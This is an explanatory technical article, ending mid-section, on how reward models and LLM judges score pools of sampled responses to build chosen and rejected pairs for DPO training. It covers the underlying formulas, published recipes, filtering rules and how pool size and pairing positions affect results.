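# Using reward models to pick chosen and rejected responses from pools of model outputs

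## What are reward models and preference pairs?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, which is higher for responses that people would tend to prefer. Developers of chat models use these numbers late in training, after the chat model has learned from raw text and example answers. Much of the training material at that stage consists of preference pairs. A preference pair is a prompt with two responses, one marked chosen and the other rejected. Training on many pairs shifts the chat model towards responses like the chosen ones. Researchers call the language model being trained the policy, a reinforcement learning term for the rule that picks the next action.

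### Why a model does the labelling

Preference pairs originally came from people, who read two responses and picked one. Collecting many good comparisons is expensive and slow (*Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) mentions data budgets of $100,000 to $1 million, more than open research groups could afford. The labels are also uneven because annotators differ in expertise, attention, values and consistency, according to a statistical survey by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, put the ceiling on accuracy for some older preference datasets at 60 to 70%, because the annotators disagreed with one another. A human label also covers only the two responses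 the annotator read, so once the policy changes, its new responses have no labels.

A reward model lets developers use a limited set of human labels to score many more responses. Developers usually copy an existing language model, replace its output layer with a small linear layer that produces a single number, and train the result on human comparisons of responses. Scoring a new response then takes one pass through the network. If a developer samples 16 responses to a prompt, this candidate pool contains 120 possible pairs, but 16 passes are enough to rank the two responses in every pair.

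The scorer can also be an LLM judge instead of a reward model in this strict sense. A judge is a general language model that a developer prompts to grade a response or compare two. Judges need no training of their own, though Lambert's textbook reports that they tend to score lower than dedicated reward models on reward-model benchmarks. In *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report*, Liu, Kawahara and colleagues (2026) used a judge to label pairs at scale for a family of open Japanese models. They sampled four responses per prompt and had gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, grade them. They took the highest-graded response as chosen and the lowest-graded one as rejected, which produced 154,561 pairs for their 8-billion-parameter model alone.

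### What a score means

Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. Write r(a) and r(b) for the scores of two responses to the same prompt. The probability that an annotator prefers a to b is then

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives about 73%, a gap of 2 about 88%, and a gap of 3 about 95%. Training fits the scores to the human labels by minimising −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over the dataset. A reward model that scores the chosen response one point higher than the rejected one has a loss of 0.31 on that pair, and one that scores it one point lower has a loss of 1.31, so training adjusts the scores most on pairs ranked in the wrong order.

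The formula treats all annotators as if they shared one set of preferences, and it gives each response a single number. A predicted 73% could therefore reflect either a real difference in quality that some annotators missed or a difference in taste between careful readers, with no way to tell which from the numbers alone.

The formula uses only the difference between two responses' scores, so adding 10 to the score of every response to a given prompt leaves each predicted preference unchanged. The added amount can differ from prompt to prompt. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, treat two reward functions as equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt, and show that equivalent functions imply the same preferences and lead to the same best policy.

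A reward model might score two answers to a cooking question 7 and 6, and two answers to a tax question −2 and −5. These scores rank the answers to each question, but we can't infer from them that the worse cooking answer is better than the better tax answer, because every training comparison was between responses to the same prompt. In practice the offsets between prompts are not arbitrary, since one network produces all the scores, but the training loss does not constrain them. A rule such as "keep every response that scores above 5" therefore has no clear meaning for this kind of reward model.

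LLM judges are different here, at least in principle. The LLM-jp-4 judge gave whole-number grades from 1 to 10 against written criteria for helpfulness, so there was a stated meaning to the team's cut-off, which dropped helpfulness pairs whose best response scored 6 or lower. Whether a judge applies its scale evenly across prompts still has to be tested.

The usual test of a reward model also uses only the order of its scores. Each item in RewardBench, a benchmark by Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, has a prompt, a response that people have verified as better, and a worse response. The reward model is correct on an item if it scores the better response higher, by any margin, and random guessing scores 50%.

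### Direct Preference Optimization

Given a set of preference pairs, the simplest common way to train on them is Direct Preference Optimization, or DPO, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced. It needs two copies of the language model. One is the policy. The other, the reference model, is usually the policy as it stood before preference training, with its weights frozen. A language model assigns a probability to any response by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens (the word fragments in which it reads and writes). Write π(y) for the probability of response y under the policy, given the prompt, and π_ref(y) for its probability under the reference model. The DPO loss for one pair is

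L = −log σ( β · [ log(π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)) − log(π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)) ] ).

Each logarithm measures how much training has changed the probability of one response. The loss falls when the probability of the chosen response rises relative to that of the rejected one. The constant β sets how much a given rise affects the loss.

This is the Bradley-Terry loss again, with β · log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) in place of the reward model's score. Rafailov and colleagues call that quantity an implicit reward. The gradient of the loss, which determines how each training step changes the model's parameters, has one part that raises the probability of the chosen response and another that lowers the probability of the rejected response. A weight between 0 and 1 multiplies both parts. The weight is large when the rejected response has the higher implicit reward, and it shrinks as the policy comes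 to favour the chosen response. At the start of training, the policy and the reference model are identical, so every implicit reward is zero and, as *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) states, every pair has a weight of one half.

Training can lower the probability of the chosen response too, because the loss depends on the difference between the two log-ratios, and that difference can grow while both probabilities shrink. According to Lambert, this happens often, with the rejected response's probability falling further. Some of the lost probability goes to responses that are not in the data, and researchers have not settled how much harm this does in practice.

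The DPO loss does not include the reward model scores that produced the pair. The sample code in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) computes the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected texts under the policy and the reference model, and uses only those four numbers. Suppose a reward model scored one pair 9.1 and 9.0, and another 9.1 and 2.0. By the reward model's own formula, the probability that the chosen response is preferred is about 52% for the first pair and nearly 100% for the second. In DPO, both pairs get the same label and start with the same weight. Some variants do use the gap between scores. REBEL, for example, adds the reward model's margin between the two responses to the training signal. In standard DPO, the size of a preference can affect the policy only through the developer's decision about which pairs to build and which to discard.

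### KL divergence and the role of β

The formula for DPO comes out of an older objective, one that also governs reinforcement learning from human feedback. The aim there is to maximise

(average reward) − β · (KL divergence of the policy from the reference model).

KL divergence, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution differs from another. For a language model, researchers estimate it by sampling responses from the policy and averaging log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) over them, where π(y) and π_ref(y) are the probabilities of response y under the policy and the reference model. It is zero when the two models are identical. With natural logarithms, it is measured in nats. A divergence of 1 nat means, roughly, that a typical response from the policy is 2.7 times as probable under the policy as under the reference model.

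The penalty is used because a reward model is reliable only on text that resembles its training data. A policy that moves too far from such text can get high scores for poor responses. This causes overoptimisation, where the score keeps rising after quality has stopped improving. The penalty also helps keep the policy from producing only a few high-scoring answers.

The objective has an exact solution. The best policy gives each response the reference model's probability multiplied by e^(r/β), rescaled so that the total is 1. With a smaller β, the same difference in reward moves the policy further from the reference model. Suppose the reference model gives two responses the same probability, but one has a reward one point higher. The best policy produces that response 2.7 times as often as the other when β = 1, 7.4 times as often when β = 0.5, and about 22,000 times as often when β = 0.1.

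Rafailov and colleagues rearranged this solution to express the reward in terms of the policy: r(y) = β · log(π(y) / π_ref(y)), plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Calculating that term would take a great deal of computation, but Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the term cancels, leaving the DPO loss. The method works because scores are comparable only between responses to the same prompt.

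No step of DPO training measures the KL divergence. The constraint enters implicitly, through the reference model, as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) puts it. A small calculation shows β at work inside the loss. Suppose training has doubled the probability of the chosen response and halved that of the rejected one. With β = 0.1 the weight on the pair has gone from 0.50 to only 0.47, so the push to separate the two responses further is almost undiminished. With β = 0.5 it is already down to 0.33. (Doubling is a smaller change than it sounds. In a response of 300 tokens it takes an average rise of about 0.2% in the probability of each token.)

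The sample code in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* sets β to 0.1 by default, while the LLM-jp-4 team used 0.5. These values can't be converted into points on the scorer's scale, because the loss doesn't use the scorer's points. Lambert says the best β depends on the model and the data.

### How reinforcement learning differs

In reinforcement learning the reward model stays in the training loop. The policy generates a response to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and the training algorithm changes the weights accordingly, over and over, with new responses each time. In the simplest form of the update, the change is proportional to

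A · ∇ log π(y),

where ∇ log π(y) is the direction that makes response y more likely and A, the advantage, says how much better the response scored than the policy's average. A response three points above average pushes three times as hard as a response one point above it, and a response below average pushes the other way. Practical algorithms such as Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) limit the size of each step, but the score still enters every update. DPO keeps only the order of two responses, and someone fixed that order before the training run began.

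Using the extra information takes more computation, because PPO has to sample from the policy throughout training and maintain another network that estimates expected reward. Liu, Shi and Sun count this among PPO's main limitations. They also point to its dependence on the reward model, whose weaknesses the policy may exploit. Lambert interprets the controlled comparisons as showing that DPO performs slightly worse than reinforcement learning. He adds that developers of leading models still use DPO widely because it is simple, and that data often matters far more than the choice of algorithm.

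The boundary between DPO and reinforcement learning is less sharp than the formulas suggest. In one experiment, *BEACON* (2025), a paper about sampling responses efficiently, trains Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with DPO in rounds. In each round, the current policy generates 16 new responses per prompt, a reward model scores them, and the highest-scored and lowest-scored responses become the next DPO pair. The data therefore changes with the policy, much as in reinforcement learning, but the loss still receives only the chosen and rejected responses, without their scores.

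### Three jobs for one scorer

The same scorer can turn up at three points in a model's life, and it helps to keep them apart.

- **Labelling data.** The scorer ranks a candidate pool, the developer keeps a pair, and standard DPO makes no further use of the scores. A mistake at this point becomes a wrong label in a fixed dataset.
- **Rewarding training.** The scorer supplies the number in each reinforcement-learning update. The policy adapts to it continuously, mistakes included.
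- **Selecting or evaluating outputs.** In best-of-N sampling the finished model writes N responses and the user receives the one with the highest score. In evaluation the scores serve to compare whole models. The policy's weights do not change in either case.

A developer can give one scorer several of these jobs, which is often convenient. *BEACON* uses the same base reward model, an 8-billion-parameter model from the Skywork series, to label DPO pairs in one experiment and to choose among sampled responses in its main experiment. In the LLM-jp-4 pipeline, gpt-oss-120b wrote most of the answers used for supervised fine-tuning, filtered them for quality, and later graded the responses of the model trained on them.

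## How does a reward model turn a pool of responses into a training pair?

A developer samples several responses to a prompt, has a scorer rate each one, and keeps two of them, usually the highest-scored as chosen and the lowest-scored as rejected. Filters then remove pairs that differ too little, or that differ in some way the developer doesn't want the policy to learn. DPO trains the policy on the pairs that remain. The developer can stop there, or start again and let the newly trained policy write the next set of responses. In pseudocode:

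```
policy = supervised fine-tuned model
for each round:
    pairs = empty list
    for each prompt x:
        pool = N responses to x, from the policy, other models, or both
        score every response in the pool
        chosen   = response with the highest score
        rejected = response with the lowest score
        if score(chosen) - score(rejected) < minimum margin:  skip x
        if score(chosen) < minimum top score:                 skip x
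        if longer length / shorter length > length limit:     skip x
        add (x, chosen, rejected) to pairs
    reference = frozen copy of policy
    policy = DPO(policy, reference, pairs)
```

With ten responses per prompt, the policy never trains on eight of them. The three lines that skip a prompt are optional, and published recipes set them very differently. Most of the recipes below pair the highest- and lowest-scoring responses, but other pairs are possible.

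### One prompt worked by hand

In this invented example, the prompt is "Why does bread go stale?" and the pool holds five responses from three models. The scorer is a reward model trained to predict human ratings from 1 to 10.

| Response | Source | Content | Tokens | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Policy | Correct about starch, no storage advice | 120 | 7.8 |
| B | Policy | Mostly blames drying, mentions starch in passing | 105 | 6.1 |
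| C | Larger model | Correct about starch, long passage on storage | 210 | 8.6 |
| D | Larger model | Correct about starch, one storage tip | 150 | 8.3 |
| E | Small model | Blames drying alone | 60 | 3.2 |

Best-versus-worst pairing selects C as chosen and E as rejected, with a reward margin of 5.4. The pair meets a minimum margin of 2 and a minimum top score of 7, since C scored 8.6. But a filter with a maximum length ratio of 1.5 drops it, because C is 3.5 times as long as E. C is the better answer because it gets the science right, but the pair doesn't indicate whether correctness or length made it the chosen response. A policy trained on many pairs like this could learn just to write longer responses.

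If the code skips the prompt at that point, it uses none of the five responses. A developer could instead choose the pair with the widest margin among those within the length limit. That pair is D over B, with a margin of 2.2 and a length ratio of 1.43, and it passes all three filters.

Different pools would have triggered the other filters. If the pool held only A, C and D, the selected pair would be C over A, and its margin of 0.8 would be too small. If the pool held only B and E, B would be chosen with a score of 6.1. The top-score filter would drop that pair because training on it would push the policy towards an answer that is only less wrong than the other.

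Unlike the minimum margin, the minimum top score only makes sense if scores are comparable across prompts, which Bradley-Terry training doesn't guarantee. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, avoid this problem by training their reward model to predict human ratings directly. They argue that with such a model, a response rated 4 on one prompt is better than a response rated 2 on another.

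### Where the procedure came from

Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) used an early version of the procedure, best-of-N fine-tuning, for *Llama 2*, a family of open-weight models from Meta. They sampled several answers to each prompt, kept only the one that their reward model scored highest, and fine-tuned the model on it as they would on a human-written example.

Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) built *UltraFeedback*, a dataset of about 64,000 prompts. For each prompt, they drew four models from a pool of 17, which ranged from GPT-4 to much weaker open models, and collected one response from each. GPT-4 then graded every response from 1 to 5 on instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. The dataset keeps all four responses, not just the best one, so anyone who trains on it has to decide how to pair them. Zephyr's developers, who trained an early open model with DPO,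 used the best of the four as chosen and one of the other three at random as rejected.

A Google team, Tianqi Liu and colleagues, started from the mathematics in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization* (2023). They argued that the training responses should ideally come from the optimal policy, which gives each response the reference model's probability multiplied by e^(r/β). Nobody can sample from that policy directly, but a reward model allows an approximation. The team drew 64 responses per prompt from the supervised fine-tuned model and kept eight of them by a random test that accepts response y with probability

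e^((r(y) − r_max) / β),

where r_max is the highest score in the pool. The top response always passes. With β = 0.5, a response one point below it passes about 14% of the time, and a response two points below it about 2% of the time. As β approaches zero, only the top response survives, which is best-of-N again. The reward model then labelled pairs drawn from the eight survivors.

*SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024), which introduced a variant of DPO with no reference model, used a simpler method. The researchers kept UltraFeedback's prompts but replaced its responses with five new ones per prompt, sampled from the model they were about to train. They set the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is, to 0.8. A separate ranking model picked the best response as chosen and the worst as rejected. *West-of-N* (2024) used the same best-versus-worst pairing to produce training data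 for reward models themselves.

### Who generates and who scores in published recipes

Several open reports give enough detail to compare, including those on NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 and on the LLM-jp-4 pipeline of Liu and colleagues, which the previous section introduced. *Olmo 3* (2025) covers a family of fully open models from the Allen Institute for AI, and *Apertus 1.5* (2026) covers open models from the Swiss AI Initiative. NVIDIA's *Generate Preference Data for DPO* is a documentation page with an example configuration, so it is better evidence of what NVIDIA suggests to users than of how the company trains its own models.

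| Recipe | Who generated | Who scored | What the developers dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 (Wang and colleagues) | The policy, 10 responses to each of 20,000 prompts | A 70-billion-parameter reward model | Tied pairs, in an earlier round with human labels |
| LLM-jp-4 (Liu and colleagues) | The policy, four responses per prompt | gpt-oss-120b | Pairs with a low top score, a small margin or a length ratio above 1.5 |
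| *Olmo 3*, judged pairs | A mixed pool that always includes weak models | GPT-4.1 | Chat and multi-turn pairs more than 100 tokens apart in length |
| *Apertus 1.5*, fixed dataset | 24 models, from 0.5 to 675 billion parameters | Qwen3-235B | Material that overlaps with test benchmarks or exceeds 3,600 tokens |
| *Apertus 1.5*, online stage | The policy, 12 responses per prompt for the 8-billion model and eight for the 70-billion model | Qwen3.6-27B | Prompts longer than 2,048 tokens |
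| NVIDIA example | One 30-billion-parameter model at two temperatures | The same model | No filter in the configuration |

Only the HelpSteer2 recipe scores responses with a reward model in the strict sense. The others use LLM judges. The pairing step is the same either way, but the scores have different properties.

The HelpSteer2 reward model predicts five separate ratings from 0 to 4, and the team combined three of them into what it calls a goodness score:

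goodness = 0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence.

A response rated 3 for helpfulness, 4 for correctness and 4 for coherence gets 6.95. If the helpfulness and correctness ratings are swapped, it gets 6.80, because correctness has slightly more weight than helpfulness. Coherence probably decides few pairs, since responses in the human-rated data averaged 3.6 out of 4 for it. The team chose the weights that best separated chosen from rejected responses on RewardBench, so a good RewardBench result for the combined score is not independent evidence that the weights are right.

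LLM judges often give whole-number grades, and with only four responses per prompt, ties are likely. When several LLM-jp-4 responses shared the top grade, the team picked one at random as the chosen response. When several shared the bottom grade, the team used up to two as rejected responses, so one prompt could yield two pairs.

The Apertus team uses a finer scale. Its judge rates each response from 1 to 5 on truthfulness, helpfulness, honesty and instruction following, with a separate request for each. The team averages the five possible grades, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each, rather than using the grade the judge prints. If the judge puts 70% on a 4 and 30% on a 5, the score for that aspect is 4.3. The final score is the mean over the four aspects. This makes exact ties rare, although a difference of 0.01 may mean very little.

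In the NVIDIA example, a model answers each prompt once at temperature 0.9 and once at 0.3, and the same model then picks the better answer. It outputs only the winner, without scores, so a developer can't filter on margin without changing the judge's instructions. The template always shows the high-temperature answer first, so if the judge tends to favour the first answer, the labels will be biased. The documentation recommends widening the gap between the two temperatures when the judge returns many ties, although the judge is only allowed to output A or B.

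*Olmo 3* shows that a good judge model can still produce poor pairs. The team first updated UltraFeedback's method with a newer judge and newer response models. A policy trained on the resulting pairs averaged 55.4 across nine benchmarks, compared with 55.5 for one trained on OLMo 2's older preference data. The team suspects that almost all the responses had become good, leaving little difference between chosen and rejected. It then included responses from weaker models in every pool and used the worst response as the rejected one, which raised the average to 57.4.

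The same report also tested unscored pairs, taking the chosen response from Qwen3 32B and the rejected response from Qwen3 0.6B on the assumption that the larger model usually answers better. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) similarly replaces all the responses in the preference data of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model with new ones from models of various sizes, then labels each pair by model size. In the Olmo 3 experiment, this rule gave an average of 57.6, about the same as the judged pairs. Combining both kinds of pair gave 60.4, up from 51.9 before preference training. The judge therefore contributed something that model size alone did not, but a developer who compares a scorer only with a model that had no preference training will overstate the value of the scoring.

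### Which pairs to discard

The simplest rule is to drop ties. Before its reward-model round, the HelpSteer2 team trained with DPO on pairs of responses to the same prompt, rated by human annotators. It discarded every pair with equal helpfulness ratings, since a tie gives DPO no preference to learn from. This removed almost three in ten pairs, leaving 7,221 from a training set of roughly 10,100.

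A minimum margin extends the same idea to near-ties, where a small scoring error could reverse the label. In the LLM-jp-4 data, helpfulness grades run from 1 to 10, and the team required a gap of at least 2 and a top grade above 6. Safety grades run from 1 to 5, and the team required a gap of at least 1 and a top grade of at least 4. The two gaps are nearly equal relative to their scales. Safety needed separate thresholds because no safety grade can exceed 6, so the helpfulness rule would have rejected every safety pair.

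Filters also change the mix of topics, sometimes by a lot, so a developer has to count the surviving pairs, not just the prompts, to know what the policy is learning from. The LLM-jp-4 team generated responses at three levels of reasoning effort. For one mathematics source, the 8-billion-parameter model's training set included 5,000 pairs at low effort and only 874 at high effort. Several other sources show a smaller drop in the same direction. A plausible explanation is that four careful attempts at the same problem tend to get similar grades, so no two are far enough apart to form a pair. The dedicated safety source supplied 1,193 of the model's 154,561 pairs, or less than 1%.

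Length limits address a different problem, which is that the chosen response can be much longer than the rejected one. In the Olmo 3 data before filtering, the chosen response was at least 538 tokens longer in about a fifth of the judged pairs. The unscored pairs had a similar skew because larger models write longer answers. The LLM-jp-4 and Olmo 3 teams both set a limit, one on the ratio of the two lengths and the other on the difference in tokens. A maximum ratio of 1.5 allows a pair with 1,000 and 1,500 tokens but excludes one with 50 and 100, while a maximum difference of 100 tokens excludes the first pair and allows the second.

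The Olmo 3 team reports lower scores after DPO with length control, especially in mathematics, where longer working tends to help. The team accepted this because its own readers nearly always preferred the shorter answers. After the later reinforcement-learning stage, the model with length control performed better than the one without it. The team conjectures that, for its 7-billion-parameter model, shorter answers made better use of the fixed token budget in that stage.

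A second scorer can also check the labels. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) rescored open DPO datasets with a separate reward model and found that, in most task categories, the rejected response scored higher in a non-trivial share of pairs. The paper takes this as support for filtering by reward. But disagreement alone doesn't show which scorer is wrong, so such a filter will also discard some correctly labelled pairs.

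None of these rules takes into account what the policy has already learned. Two pairs could have the same reward margin even though the policy already strongly favours the chosen response in one and the rejected response in the other. *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (2025) proposes ranking pairs by how far the reward model's margin exceeds the margin implied by the policy's own probabilities. The highest-ranked pairs are those where the policy and the reward model disagree most. Some of these disagreements will be the policy's mistakes, but others will be the reward model's, and training on those would teach the policy an error. The paper therefore adds a correction for noise in the reward model.

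### Training and repeating

The β values in these recipes are hard to compare. The HelpSteer2 team used 0.001 and the LLM-jp-4 team used 0.5. The Apertus team used 0.1 in its online stage and 25 on its fixed dataset, but with the fixed dataset the training code divides β by the length of the response, so 25 comes to about 0.08 for a 300-token response. With the HelpSteer2 value, the loss hardly restrains the policy. Even when the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected responses are 100 apart, the weight on the pair has only fallen from 0.5 to about 0.48, so a very low learning rate and a short run have to limit the policy's movement instead.

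Some developers train on the scores themselves. *Apertus* (2025), the report on the previous generation of the Swiss models, scored its responses with a pretrained reward model and trained with Quantile Reward Policy Optimization (QRPO), a method whose loss includes the reward. QRPO performed about as well as DPO on the 8-billion-parameter model and better on the 70-billion-parameter model. The team still went back to DPO for version 1.5.

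After one round of training, the old pairs no longer represent what the policy writes. *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (2025) compares several ways of running alignment in rounds, and its offline version needs new responses from the updated policy and new labels for them in each round. HelpSteer2 includes a small test of a second round. The first round, on human-labelled pairs, raised the model's score on Arena Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, from 39.6 to 41.8. The second, on pairs labelled by the reward model, raised it to 42.5. The 95% confidence interval on each figure is more than two points either way, so the second gain could easily be noise. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of mostly simpler requests, the score fell in both rounds, from 32.9 to 30.7 and then to 29.2.

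Online DPO shortens each round to a single batch. For each batch of 256 prompts, the Apertus team had its 8-billion-parameter model write 12 responses to every prompt. The judge scored them, the best and worst responses to each prompt formed a pair, and the model was updated on these pairs before the next batch. The full run took 948 steps, used about 2.9 million responses, and finished in under 12 hours. To score responses fast enough, the team replaced its 235-billion-parameter judge with the 27-billion-parameter one and scored only helpfulness, having found that the four aspects were highly correlated.

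In a separate experiment with eight responses per prompt, the team compared online and offline DPO from the same 8-billion-parameter checkpoint. The checkpoint scored 80.2 on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows checkable instructions such as a word limit. Online DPO raised the score to 86.1, while offline DPO scored 80.0. The comparison can't isolate the value of repeating, because the online run also took all its responses from the policy and used a different judge. The result also didn't carry over directly to the 70-billion-parameter model, which produced short, brittle answers when the team applied online DPO alone. The team instead trained that model on the fixed dataset before running the online stage.

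## Which two responses should be paired, and how many should be sampled?

Pairing the best response with the worst works well for a pool of about five responses. It starts to fail in much larger pools, because the lowest-scoring response makes a poor rejected response. A developer can avoid most of this problem by pairing the large pool's best response with one whose score is low but not extreme. The direct evidence comes from open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, tested mostly on general chat requests.

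### What a larger pool does to the pair

Suppose the scores of a policy's responses to one prompt follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. As the pool grows, the expected best score moves slowly further above the mean, and by symmetry the expected worst score moves equally far below it. The best of five responses scores 1.16σ above the mean on average, and doubling that distance takes about 60 responses.

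*Finding the Sweet Spot* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tested how the number of responses sampled per prompt affects training. The team used two versions each of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, one they had fine-tuned themselves on example conversations and the developer's own instruction-tuned release. Each of the four models wrote between 5 and 200 responses to every UltraFeedback prompt. The team scored the responses with the reward model ArmoRM, then used DPO to train each model on pairs of its highest- and lowest-scoring responses.

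The main test was AlpacaEval 2, in which an LLM judge compares a model's answers to 805 requests with those of a fixed GPT-4 model. The length-controlled win rate is the share of comparisons the model wins after a statistical correction for answer length. The table's win rates are the team's results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, including one run with 400 responses. The other columns are calculated for normally distributed scores.

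| Responses per prompt | Expected best score | Expected reward margin | Win rate after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | μ + 0.56σ | 1.13σ | 31.9% |
| 5 | μ + 1.16σ | 2.33σ | 45.2% |
| 20 | μ + 1.87σ | 3.73σ | 46.9% |
| 60 | μ + 2.32σ | 4.64σ | 43.0% |
| 200 | μ + 2.75σ | 5.49σ | 43.1% |
| 400 | μ + 2.97σ | 5.94σ | 42.0% |

Before DPO, the model's win rate was 23.8%. Sampling five responses instead of two raised the win rate after DPO by 13 points, far more than any later change. Going from five to 20 added less than two points, and sampling more than 20 lowered the win rate. The other models showed no lasting benefit from large pools either. Results for the fine-tuned Llama and Mistral models fluctuated, while Mistral-7B-Instruct improved slightly before declining.

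### Seven positions and 21 pairings

To find out whether the chosen or the rejected response was causing the problem, Xiao and colleagues sampled 200 responses per prompt and picked out seven: the lowest-scored, the highest-scored, and those closest to μ − 2σ, μ − σ, μ, μ + σ and μ + 2σ. They calculated μ and σ separately for each prompt. Seven responses can be paired in 21 ways, with the higher-scored response always as the chosen one, so the team built 21 datasets for each of the four models and trained 84 policies.

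In most cases, the best pairing used a response at μ + 2σ as chosen and one at μ − 2σ as rejected. It gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct a win rate of 48.18%, about 3 points more than pairing the best and worst of five responses and 5 points more than pairing the best and worst of the same pool of 200. A narrower pair, with μ + 2σ as chosen and μ + σ as rejected, gave a win rate of only 34.63%. Even so, none of the 84 policies fell below the model it started from.

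The team repeated 11 of the pairings for Llama-3-8B-Instruct with 400 responses per prompt. The win rates show more clearly how much the rejected response matters.

| Rejected response | Highest score as chosen | μ + 2σ as chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest score | 42.0% | 39.4% |
| μ − 2σ | 49.1% | 50.7% |
| μ − σ | 48.3% | 48.4% |
| μ | 48.2% | 46.8% |
| μ + σ | 42.3% | 35.2% |
| μ + 2σ | 28.4% | – |

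In Xiao and colleagues' experiments, with the highest-scored response as chosen, results differ by less than a point between a rejected response of average score and one two standard deviations below average (μ − 2σ). Results are worse when the rejected response is nearly as good as the chosen one or comes from the very bottom of the pool. The paper's conclusion that a rejected response at μ − 2σ is crucial is therefore stronger than its results support.

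If scores are normally distributed, about nine of 400 responses fall below μ − 2σ, so the response at that position is roughly the tenth worst. Using it instead of the worst response raised the win rate by 7 points.

The team also tried positions at 3σ and 4σ from the mean and found no meaningful difference from using the highest and lowest scores. This result adds little, because a pool of 200 rarely contains a response that far out, and when it doesn't, the response closest to μ + 4σ is the highest-scored one.

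### Best of many, worst of five

The team's practical method takes the best of all n responses as chosen and the worst of five randomly selected responses as rejected. With n = 5, this is ordinary best-versus-worst pairing. As n grows, the chosen response keeps improving while the rejected response stays equally bad on average.

Xiao and colleagues describe the worst of five responses as a stand-in for μ − 2σ, but the approximation is loose. The worst of five has an expected score of μ − 1.16σ, around the 12th percentile of the policy's responses, whereas μ − 2σ is around the 2nd. The worst of five scores below μ − 2σ in only about 11% of pools. The method probably works anyway because any response scoring between μ − 2σ and the mean is acceptable as the rejected one.

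With this rule, all four models improved as n rose from 5 to 200, apart from a slight drop for Llama-3-8B-Instruct between 100 and 200. The gains shrank as n grew. With a Skywork reward model as the scorer instead of ArmoRM, performance rose and then levelled off. Scores on standard academic tests didn't fall. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 75.1% before DPO to 77.3% with n = 200.

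The size of the benefit is less certain than its direction. SimPO's developers had reported a win rate of 48.2% for the same model, trained with DPO on five responses per prompt. Xiao and colleagues got 45.2% with much the same recipe, and that gap is as large as the claimed improvement from better pairing. The best result that Xiao's team compared with the published 48.2% was 49.1%, less than a point higher, and it took 400 responses per prompt, 80 times as many. The decline of best-versus-worst pairing in large pools is better supported, because it appeared in several models and also when the team trained with SimPO instead of DPO.

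A developer may not need a special pairing rule. For 27 draws from a normal distribution, the expected lowest value is almost exactly μ − 2σ and the expected highest is almost exactly μ + 2σ. Pairing the best response with the worst in a pool of 20 to 30 therefore comes close to the positions that did best among the 21, and the 46.9% at 20 responses is consistent with this.

### Why the lowest-scored response does harm

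Xiao and colleagues suspect overfitting. Pairs of the highest and lowest scores gave the lowest training loss of the datasets they compared, yet the resulting policies did worse on AlpacaEval. The team also offers a mathematical argument. For large n, the expected best score is approximately μ + σ√(2 ln n), so the margin between best and worst keeps growing. Put a large margin into the Bradley-Terry loss and the sigmoid saturates, leaving little to learn. (The approximation is rough at these sizes. For five draws it gives 1.79σ where the true value is 1.16σ.)

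This argument is incomplete because it relies on the reward model's margin, which standard DPO doesn't use. A wide margin can therefore affect training only through the text of the chosen and rejected responses.

This might happen because the worst of 400 responses may be broken, for instance cut off, repetitive or in the wrong language. A policy can learn to tell such a response from a good one without learning what makes an answer good, and it would rarely have written the broken response anyway. The low training loss is consistent with this explanation, but the win rates alone can't confirm it. The scorer's errors are also concentrated at extreme scores (see the next section).

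### What pairs from a pool can teach in principle

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, analyzed mathematically what a reward model would learn from best-of-N pairs if it had unlimited data and the scorer ranked every response correctly. They studied a new reward model trained on the pairs, not a policy trained with DPO, but the answer also helps with DPO.

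Start with the probability that a particular response y ends up as the best of N. Let F(y) be the probability that a random response from the policy scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) the probability that it scores strictly lower. With no ties between different responses, the two differ by the probability of y itself. For y to be the best, every response must score no higher than y, and at least one must be y. This gives

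P_best(y) = F(y)^N − F⁻(y)^N.

The same reasoning from the other end gives

P_worst(y) = (1 − F⁻(y))^N − (1 − F(y))^N.

If the policy writes its best possible response 10% of the time, then F = 1 and F⁻ = 0.9 for that response. With N = 5, it is the best of the pool with probability 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%. It is the worst only if all five samples are that same response, which has a probability of 1 in 100,000.

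Pukdee and colleagues first analyse a simplified case in which the chosen response is the best of one pool and the rejected response is the worst of a second, independent pool. Under the Bradley-Terry loss, the ideal reward is then

r(y) = log( P_best(y) / P_worst(y) ),

plus a term that depends only on the prompt. A response gets a high reward if it is often the best and rarely the worst. The response in the example gets log(41,000), or about 10.6.

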